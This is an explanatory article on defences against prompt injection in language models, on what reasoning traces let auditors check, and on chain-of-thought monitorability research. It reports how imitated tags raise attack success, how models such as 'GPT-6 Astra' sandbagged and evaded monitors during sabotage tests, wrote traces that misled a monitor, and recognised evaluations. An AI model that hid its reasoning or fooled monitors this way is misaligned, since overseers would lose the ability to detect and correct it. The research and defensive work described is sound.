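Putting text inside a genuine tag does not reliably reduce its authority, and an imitated tag can increase it. Many tags have a reserved token, which marks every real boundary during training. The tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, can also split the same characters into ordinary tokens. Both versions look identical when converted back to text.

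Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, used this to measure how much of an imitated tag's effect comes from the reserved token. They compared attacks whose text was identical and whose tags differed only in encoding. Splitting a tag also lengthens the input, so they added the same number of tokens elsewhere in the reserved version. The difference in attack success rate (ASR) is

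$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{reserved, length matched}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{split}}$$

On three of four model families, Δ was between 39 and 66 percentage points, so splitting the imitated tags stopped many of the attacks. On Qwen3-8B, Δ was only 8 points, because the model still identified the imitated tags from their text when it reasoned. Δ rose to 50 points when the researchers suppressed its reasoning. Reasoning therefore made this model more vulnerable to imitations that contained no reserved tokens.

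Developers can configure a tokenizer to split such tags in untrusted text, but the standard setting covers only tokens that the configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of those, used by 255 of the models, the setting did not apply to tool tags.

A plain text log does not show whether the model received a tag as one reserved token or as several ordinary tokens. An auditor investigating this kind of attack needs the token IDs that the server sent to the model, or at least the tokenizer's exact configuration.

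### Marking the source of every token

The application usually has a record of where each piece of text came from, so it can supply the source as a label, separately from the text. An attacker who writes a web page then cannot change its label. Researchers have tried several ways of putting these labels into the model.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the vector that represents each token before it enters the first layer. An instruction token keeps its usual vector, while the same token in data gets a rotated one. The rotation takes the vector's dimensions in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

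$$(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow (-x_2, x_1)$$

Rotating the vectors of data tokens keeps their length and adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn the difference. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary examples that contained no attacks. To measure separation, they put an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored high if it obeyed the instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 points, depending on the model. An earlier method, which adds a learned vector to data tokens instead of rotating them, did not consistently raise it.

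Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, put the label into attention, the operation that determines how much information each token takes from earlier ones. In their Provenance-Aware Transformers, the score between tokens *i* and *j* includes a term for their sources *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>j</sub>*:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

The first part is the usual score. *B* is strongly negative when a user token or a token of the model's own output attends to untrusted text, and starts at zero for all other pairs. A value of −10, for example, would cut the attention weight on an untrusted token, before normalisation, to less than 1/20,000 of what it would otherwise be.

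In *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026), small trained networks alter the model's activations only at positions the application has marked, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The alteration means roughly "do not execute instructions here".

The table compares the first two methods with models that had the same training without source marking, and it compares overlays with the unmodified model. The tests differ, so the table does not rank the methods.

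| Method | Test | Attack success without marking | With marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIDE | BIPIA text tasks, average of several models | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| ASIDE | StruQ out-of-distribution set, average of several models | 45% | 36% |
| Provenance-Aware Transformers | PI-Attack, Mistral-7B | 17.8% | 0.03% |
| Semantic Overlays | AgentDojo, Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 0% |
| Semantic Overlays | PIArena, with attacks rewritten to get past the defence | 97% | 10.8% |

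The near-zero rates for Provenance-Aware Transformers depend on labels that a real application may not have. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, only the planted instruction is labelled untrusted, and the text around it is labelled permitted. An application that fetches a recipe page can label the whole page untrusted, but it can't identify the line an attacker added. If it labels the whole page, the model can make little use of the recipe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method also suppresses legitimate content, and suggest finer labels as a remedy.

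Penman's tests are closer to ordinary use because the application marks the whole passage. The model could still copy all 500 test passages exactly, and it scored 48.4 on questions about marked passages, compared with 48.8 without the marks. The defence is weaker against an attacker who has the model's weights. Such attacks succeeded on 72% of 50 items, and on 14% after further training against them.

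*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible when instructions and data share one representation and nothing enforces a separation. The second condition matters because developers can enforce a separation outside the model. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, convert untrusted text into restricted data types before it reaches the part of the system that acts. A banking agent built this way might receive an amount and a date from a bill instead of the whole document. A number cannot contain an instruction to make a second transfer, but it could still be wrong if the bill is false. The method suits tasks that need only a few values from a document better than tasks that depend on its full wording.

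### What each form of trace lets an auditor check

The provider of a hosted model may return a raw trace, a summary, an empty field, or an encrypted block that the customer can store and send back but not read.

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The exact wording, and whether the model mentioned the planted text | Influences that the model did not write down |
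| Provider's summary | The main steps, as the summary describes them | Whether a detail missing from the summary was also missing from the trace |
| Encrypted block | Whether the block has changed, if the provider verifies it | The content, unless the provider decrypts it |
| Nothing | The input, the tool calls and the answer | What the model noticed or intended |

Suppose a banking agent's raw trace reads, "The bill asks for a second transfer. This is probably a note from the user, so I will make both payments." A summary might read, "Reviewed the bill and prepared the payments." This summary is accurate but omits the sentence that explains why the attack worked. A summary is therefore better evidence when it mentions an injection than when it doesn't. If a language model writes the summary, instructions quoted in the trace could in principle influence that model too.

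An encrypted block can help a later investigation if the provider agrees to decrypt it. A valid signature would show that the text was not changed after signing, but not that the reasoning was complete or faithful. When no text arrives, as with the empty traces in the Sarvam study, even a cooperative provider may have nothing more to disclose.

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes how three large providers handle reasoning traces. OpenAI hides the raw chain of thought from users and discusses it as something to monitor. Google returns only summaries of Gemini's thoughts. Anthropic provides what the paper calls "controlled transparency" into Claude's extended thinking. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen3 can record the full trace, as Lu and colleagues did in their experiments.

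An auditor can't recover a hidden trace by asking the model to repeat it. Lu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-14B under a system prompt meant to protect its reasoning. They compared the repeated text with the hidden trace from the same run using ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order. The score was only 0.13. A more elaborate prompt raised it to 0.48, but that prompt also changed the hidden reasoning, so the repeated text scored only 0.29 against the trace from an ordinary run.

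### Personal data, secrets and competitors

A raw trace can contain information that the answer leaves out. If a clinic's assistant checks a patient's file for the date of an appointment, its answer may give only the date while its trace repeats the diagnosis. Lu and colleagues cite research showing that traces can reveal personal information even when the final answer has been cleaned. Traces can also contain passwords and confidential instructions. A clinic that filters only the answers would miss these leaks, and one that keeps traces for audit has another sensitive record to protect.

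Removing private details before an audit reduces the harm of exposing them but can also remove evidence. If an injection tells an agent to send out a password, the auditor needs to know whether the password appeared in the trace. Replacing each secret with a consistent label, such as "password 1", would let the auditor follow the secret through the trace and the tool calls without seeing its value.

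Providers also have a commercial reason to hide traces, because competitors can use them to train other models. Lu and colleagues write that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported attempts to copy their models' abilities by using the models' outputs. To measure how much traces help with such copying, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on material from Qwen3 models and tested it on mathematics and programming.

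Training on the full hidden traces gave the best average result. Training on reasoning that the researchers had obtained through prompts alone gave 96.7% of that result. By the paper's ratios, summaries gave about 77% and final answers alone about 46%. Summaries therefore only partly protect a provider's investment. The experiment used one small student model and mostly mathematical training data, so the percentages may differ for other models and subjects.

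Hiding the trace may also protect less than providers expect, since the prompts recovered nearly all of the trace's training value without access to it. Lu and colleagues did not try this on commercial models, whose terms restrict it and whose defences may be stronger. Auditors are more certain to lose information when the trace is hidden, because the recovered text can be good enough to train a model without being an accurate record of a particular run.

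### Who should have access

Showing traces to everyone helps research. Most of the experiments on injections and hints in traces used models whose reasoning outsiders could read, so other researchers can repeat them without a provider's permission. Users could also notice mistakes that a provider's own monitor misses. But a public trace gives competitors training material and may show an attacker why an attempt failed.

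Restricted access avoids much of this exposure. A provider could keep full traces for a limited time and release the relevant ones to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. It would also have to release the other records of those runs, including the token numbers. But the provider controls the evidence. It could omit a run or supply only a summary, and an outsider might not be able to tell.

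Customers could limit that control by keeping their own records. If the provider returned a signed, encrypted block for each run, an auditor could later ask for those blocks to be decrypted and notice if one was missing. The provider would give up little secrecy in ordinary use, but the customer would still depend on the provider to cooperate after an incident.

The business that operates an agent has a stronger claim to the raw traces than the general public, because it already has access to most of the data the agent reads and needs to find out quickly whether a planted instruction caused a payment or a leak. For the people who talk to the agent, a list of its actions and sources would often be more useful than its reasoning, and safer to share, since a trace may contain other customers' data or the operator's confidential instructions.

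## What makes the trace a weaker or stronger monitoring signal

An auditor who obtains a complete, unaltered trace still depends on the model having written down what influenced it. How often a model does so varies with the task, the length of the reasoning and the model's training. OpenAI has published most of the measurements, and its assessment became less optimistic between December 2025 and November 2026.

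### Tasks that need written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, gives two reasons why a trace might reveal misbehaviour. The model may be unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning, or it may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

A model's architecture limits how many consecutive operations it can perform in one pass, so a task with enough dependent steps forces it to write some of them out. Models also learn from human text, so they usually use words in their ordinary meanings. Korbak and colleagues combine these points in the "externalized reasoning property", which holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks a model must use its trace as working memory, and that by default people can understand that trace.

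Some researchers expect many of the worst harms to need long planning. For example, an agent that copied its own weights out of a company unnoticed would have to work through many steps, and part of the plan should appear in the trace. But long planning guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, so the incriminating part could still be missing. Some dangerous actions also need hardly any reasoning.

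Many prompt injections are of this easy kind, since changing a password or sending a payment can take a single tool call. In the AgentDojo replays by Jia and colleagues, Qwen3-8B often followed the injection with thinking off, so it did not need a trace to comply. The reasoning still affected what the agent did when thinking was on, but an auditor looking for a simple injection relies mainly on the model's tendency to write down its reasoning. That tendency is enough to catch the agent Korbak and colleagues describe, which writes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". It might not be enough for the agent that changed a password without mentioning it in the first half of its trace.

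The argument would be stronger for an injection that required the agent to search many files, combine what it found and avoid detection. Even then, the architecture requires only that the steps pass through tokens, and tool calls and their results are tokens too. An agent that searches a mailbox, reads the result and searches again can carry information from step to step without writing anything between its think tags, so a monitor needs to see the whole run.

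### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them. They are of three kinds.

| Kind | What the researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the input and check whether a monitor can tell why the behaviour changed | Add a hint to a question |
| Process | Choose a problem with few valid solutions and check whether a monitor can tell which steps the model took | A mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve |
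| Outcome property | Measure a property of the output and check whether a monitor can predict it | Code written to game its tests |

Intervention evaluations most resemble an audit for prompt injection, because the researchers know what they added and the monitor has to find its influence.

OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean². In its standard form, this is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags (the true-positive rate) multiplied by the share of negative cases that it leaves alone (the true-negative rate):

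$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

Suppose a hint influenced 50 of 100 runs. A monitor that flags 40 of those 50 and 5 of the other 50 has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.9, which multiply to a score of 0.72. Flagging every run or none gives a score of 0, and flagging runs at random gives at most 0.25 on average.

Even with a score of 0.72, fewer than 1% of this monitor's alarms would be real if only one run in 1,000 were compromised.

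A single run cannot show whether a hint influenced the answer, because the model might have chosen that answer anyway. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe how OpenAI estimates the influence. The researchers run each problem 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it, then subtract one rate from the other:

$$\widehat{TE} = \hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_0$$

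Here $\hat{p}_1$ is the share of runs that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and $\hat{p}_0$ is the share when it is absent. If the model gives the hinted answer in 24 of 30 runs with the hint and 6 of 30 without it, the total effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Dividing by 0.80 gives 0.75, so the hint accounts for at least 75% of the hinted answers, or about 18 of the 24. The other six runs might have ended the same way without the hint, so a monitor that finds no influence in them may be right. OpenAI uses this ratio to adjust the score for intervention evaluations.

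Small samples can make a hint appear to have an effect when it has none. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI at first kept every problem with a measured total effect above zero, but a useless hint will meet that standard about half the time. They now use 60% of the runs to check that the effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error, and calculate the score from the other 40%. If they used the same runs for both, the lucky results that passed the check would also inflate the estimate.

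This correction removed a false warning from one reinforcement learning run, in which monitors had seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). After about 600 training steps, the model was hardly sandbagging at all, and many of the supposed cases were ordinary wrong answers with no sandbagging to detect. With the new filter, too few valid problems remained for OpenAI to report a score.

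### What a monitor gains from the trace

In almost every setting in the December 2025 study, monitors that read traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Most of the reasoning models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Monitorability was very low, however, on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can tell when a model changes its judgement to please the user.

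Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained a series of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations. OpenAI found that a small model reasoning at length could often nearly match the capability of a large model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. It calls the extra compute, or the slight loss of capability, a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences could come from chance variation between training runs.

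Stronger monitors did better, and extra reasoning by the monitor helped more when the monitor could see the agent's trace. Asking the agent a follow-up question after it had finished, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", also helped when the monitor saw both the reply and the new trace. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply. This fits the experiments by Hao and colleagues, in which models often gave false explanations when asked about an omission afterwards.

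The evaluations do not directly measure how well a monitor would detect injections in ordinary use. An injected payment leaves a tool call, so reading the trace may help less with payments than it did in these tests.

### Coverage, legibility and language

A monitor can fail because the trace lacks the relevant information or because the monitor cannot understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes coverage, whether the trace includes the information, from legibility, whether the monitor can follow it. It uses a language model to rate traces for both, which takes far fewer resources than running a full set of misbehaviour tests. These ratings can show that a trace has become harder to follow, but a clear and apparently complete trace may still omit an influence that the rater doesn't know about.

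A trace can be useful for monitoring without being completely faithful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor can still follow the calculation by filling in that fact. It cannot fill in an omitted prompt injection the same way, because general knowledge would not reveal that a particular web page had influenced the model.

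Language may also affect coverage. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) links lower-resource languages, which have less training text, to more faithful traces. The necessity argument may explain this, since a model that handles a language less well may depend more on written steps. Auditors might not benefit, because the monitor may also be worse at reading that language. The Sarvam study included Tamil and Tanglish but had too few runs to show whether stated intent was more informative in one language than another.

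### Chain-of-thought controllability

Even an informative trace would be less reliable if the model could change it on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, a test of chain-of-thought controllability, which is a model's ability to follow instructions about its own trace. Each of the test's more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that comply.

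OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists five from OpenAI, three Claude models, two versions each of Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and DeepSeek-R1. Scores for current frontier models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI may have excluded that model from the frontier range because it was already a year old.

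The models followed instructions about their final outputs much better than instructions about their traces, complying with 37.8% to 69.3% of them according to The Decoder, so they understood the instructions. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it wrote in its trace that it had already used the word, then used it four more times.

In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, although the effect levelled off. Longer reasoning reduced control. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered the control score of a 7B Olmo 3 model by more than a factor of ten.

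Longer traces are more likely to break an instruction, partly because they contain more sentences in which to break it. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking an instruction in each sentence, a 20-sentence trace complies about 67% of the time and a 200-sentence trace only about 2% of the time. Comparisons between models therefore need traces of similar length.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores by at most about four points. Prompts that OpenAI optimized automatically to increase control worked on the instructions used to develop them but mostly failed on new kinds of instructions. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time, but did not know why it was low or whether it would stay low.

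Following a rule about lowercase letters is also much simpler than hiding a reason for an action, so a low score is reassuring only if the two abilities are related. The test is still relevant to prompt injection, because a model that follows a user's instructions about its trace might also follow a third party's.

### GPT-6 Astra

The scores rose sharply within six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these results from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. All are for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

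| Model | Trace instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra thus controlled its trace about as well as the models in the March study had controlled their final outputs. The traces were similar in length, so length cannot explain the difference.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. In tests of what Astra can do when instructed to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without being caught and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, though a monitor that missed more of this behaviour would also raise fewer flags.

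OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, and suggested that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is the necessity argument again, and it leaves simple injections a concern because following them may take little reasoning. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning tokens, even at the highest reasoning settings, so an agent can evidently complete some demanding tasks without using its trace as working memory.

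OpenAI also reported that Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than Sol. Fewer attacks may therefore succeed against Astra, but those that do could be harder to find in the trace.

Later tests suggest that a trace can mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a security simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when given the actions without the full trace, and 51% when given both.

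According to Exame, OpenAI's system card neither gives the number of records nor explains the gap. With 30 or more independent records in each condition, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The institute warned that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. Shared blind spots alone would not explain the gap, because the same monitor reviewed the records both times. The trace may have contained a justification that the monitor accepted.

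This result conflicts with the December 2025 finding that traces help monitors in almost every setting. The new result comes from one simulation with one pair of models, so it does not show that traces usually do harm, but it does support checking an agent's actions before reading its trace.

### Pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examined why models were becoming harder to monitor. It used two indirect measures, controllability and how well a model reasons without a trace. The second is relevant because a model that can do more in its activations needs to write less. For example, a model that can work out (38 + 47) × 6 − 129 in one pass doesn't need to write the intermediate results, 85 and 510.

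The study found that better pretraining increases this ability. The researchers measured pretraining by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the average

$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the company's recent models below 0.8. With natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token and 0.8 to 45%. Lower perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, so developers cannot easily avoid this effect while they continue to improve their models.

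The November study also revised earlier results on training.

| Factor | Earlier evidence | November 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Large models reasoning briefly were harder to monitor than smaller ones reasoning at length | Lower perplexity improves reasoning without a trace |
| Architecture | Korbak and colleagues warned about models that reason in their activations | Some changes improve reasoning without a trace |
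| Reinforcement learning | Two large runs did not materially reduce monitorability; control fell sharply in one small model | Can increase control over the trace |
| Model-generated training data | Not among the factors in OpenAI's two earlier studies | Can increase control over the trace |

The change is clearest for reinforcement learning. In March, OpenAI presented its effect on controllability as reassuring, but the strongest example was a small model trained on mathematics. The December result is not directly contradicted, because it concerned monitorability rather than controllability, and OpenAI warned at the time that much larger training runs might reduce monitorability. OpenAI now expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

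The role of architecture in Astra's case is less clear. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI blamed the model's greater capability and ruled out its architectural changes. Those changes included recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. This extra computation could in principle replace written steps. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with the November finding only if Astra's particular changes had little effect.

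The study's two measures are useful as early warnings, but they don't show how often a monitor would fail. A model may write out its steps even if it can solve the problem without a trace, and being able to rewrite its trace doesn't mean it has a reason to hide anything. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some of OpenAI's trials, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. A developer still has to test whether monitors catch actual misbehaviour.

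Models can recognise those direct tests, however. Exame reports another OpenAI study from November in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test. In records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. A model may behave or reason differently when it recognises a test, so a monitor's test score may not apply to ordinary use.

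### How developers have responded

Training pressure or tampering can make a trace look benign without changing the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid grading traces when it assigns rewards, so that training rewards the result rather than how the reasoning looks. Korbak and colleagues note that this policy has a drawback, because supervising the reasoning directly might make some models safer.

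OpenAI has also broken the policy by accident, grading traces while training some of its models. It investigated the consequences and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably not substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found this largely convincing. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI has since added a system that scans its training runs for such grading.

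Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding traces deliberately, but only for being informative about the model's own output. The standard measure of this is mutual information, the average over questions, traces and answers of

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q, z)}{P(a \mid q)}$$

The value is about 1.5 if the trace raises the probability of the model's answer from 20% to 90%, and 0 if the trace leaves that probability unchanged. The training needs no monitor or labelled examples of misbehaviour, so it does not teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

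The method improved monitorability in all three test models whose earlier training had made their traces less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses in models without this damage. However, it applies a reward to the trace, which OpenAI tries to avoid. A monitor could also predict an action well from a trace that doesn't mention the web page that prompted it.

OpenAI has also added checks that do not depend on the trace alone. It monitors complete runs of its most capable models inside the company, including actions and reasoning, and has extended monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. It reports monitorability and controllability in its system cards and is investigating monitors that read a model's activations. Dong and colleagues' probes for injections take this approach.

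These measures have not reversed the trend. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits to further pretraining progress, based on perplexity and other measurements. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, companies would not cross a limit until monitoring had reached a specific milestone, such as a working successor to trace monitoring.
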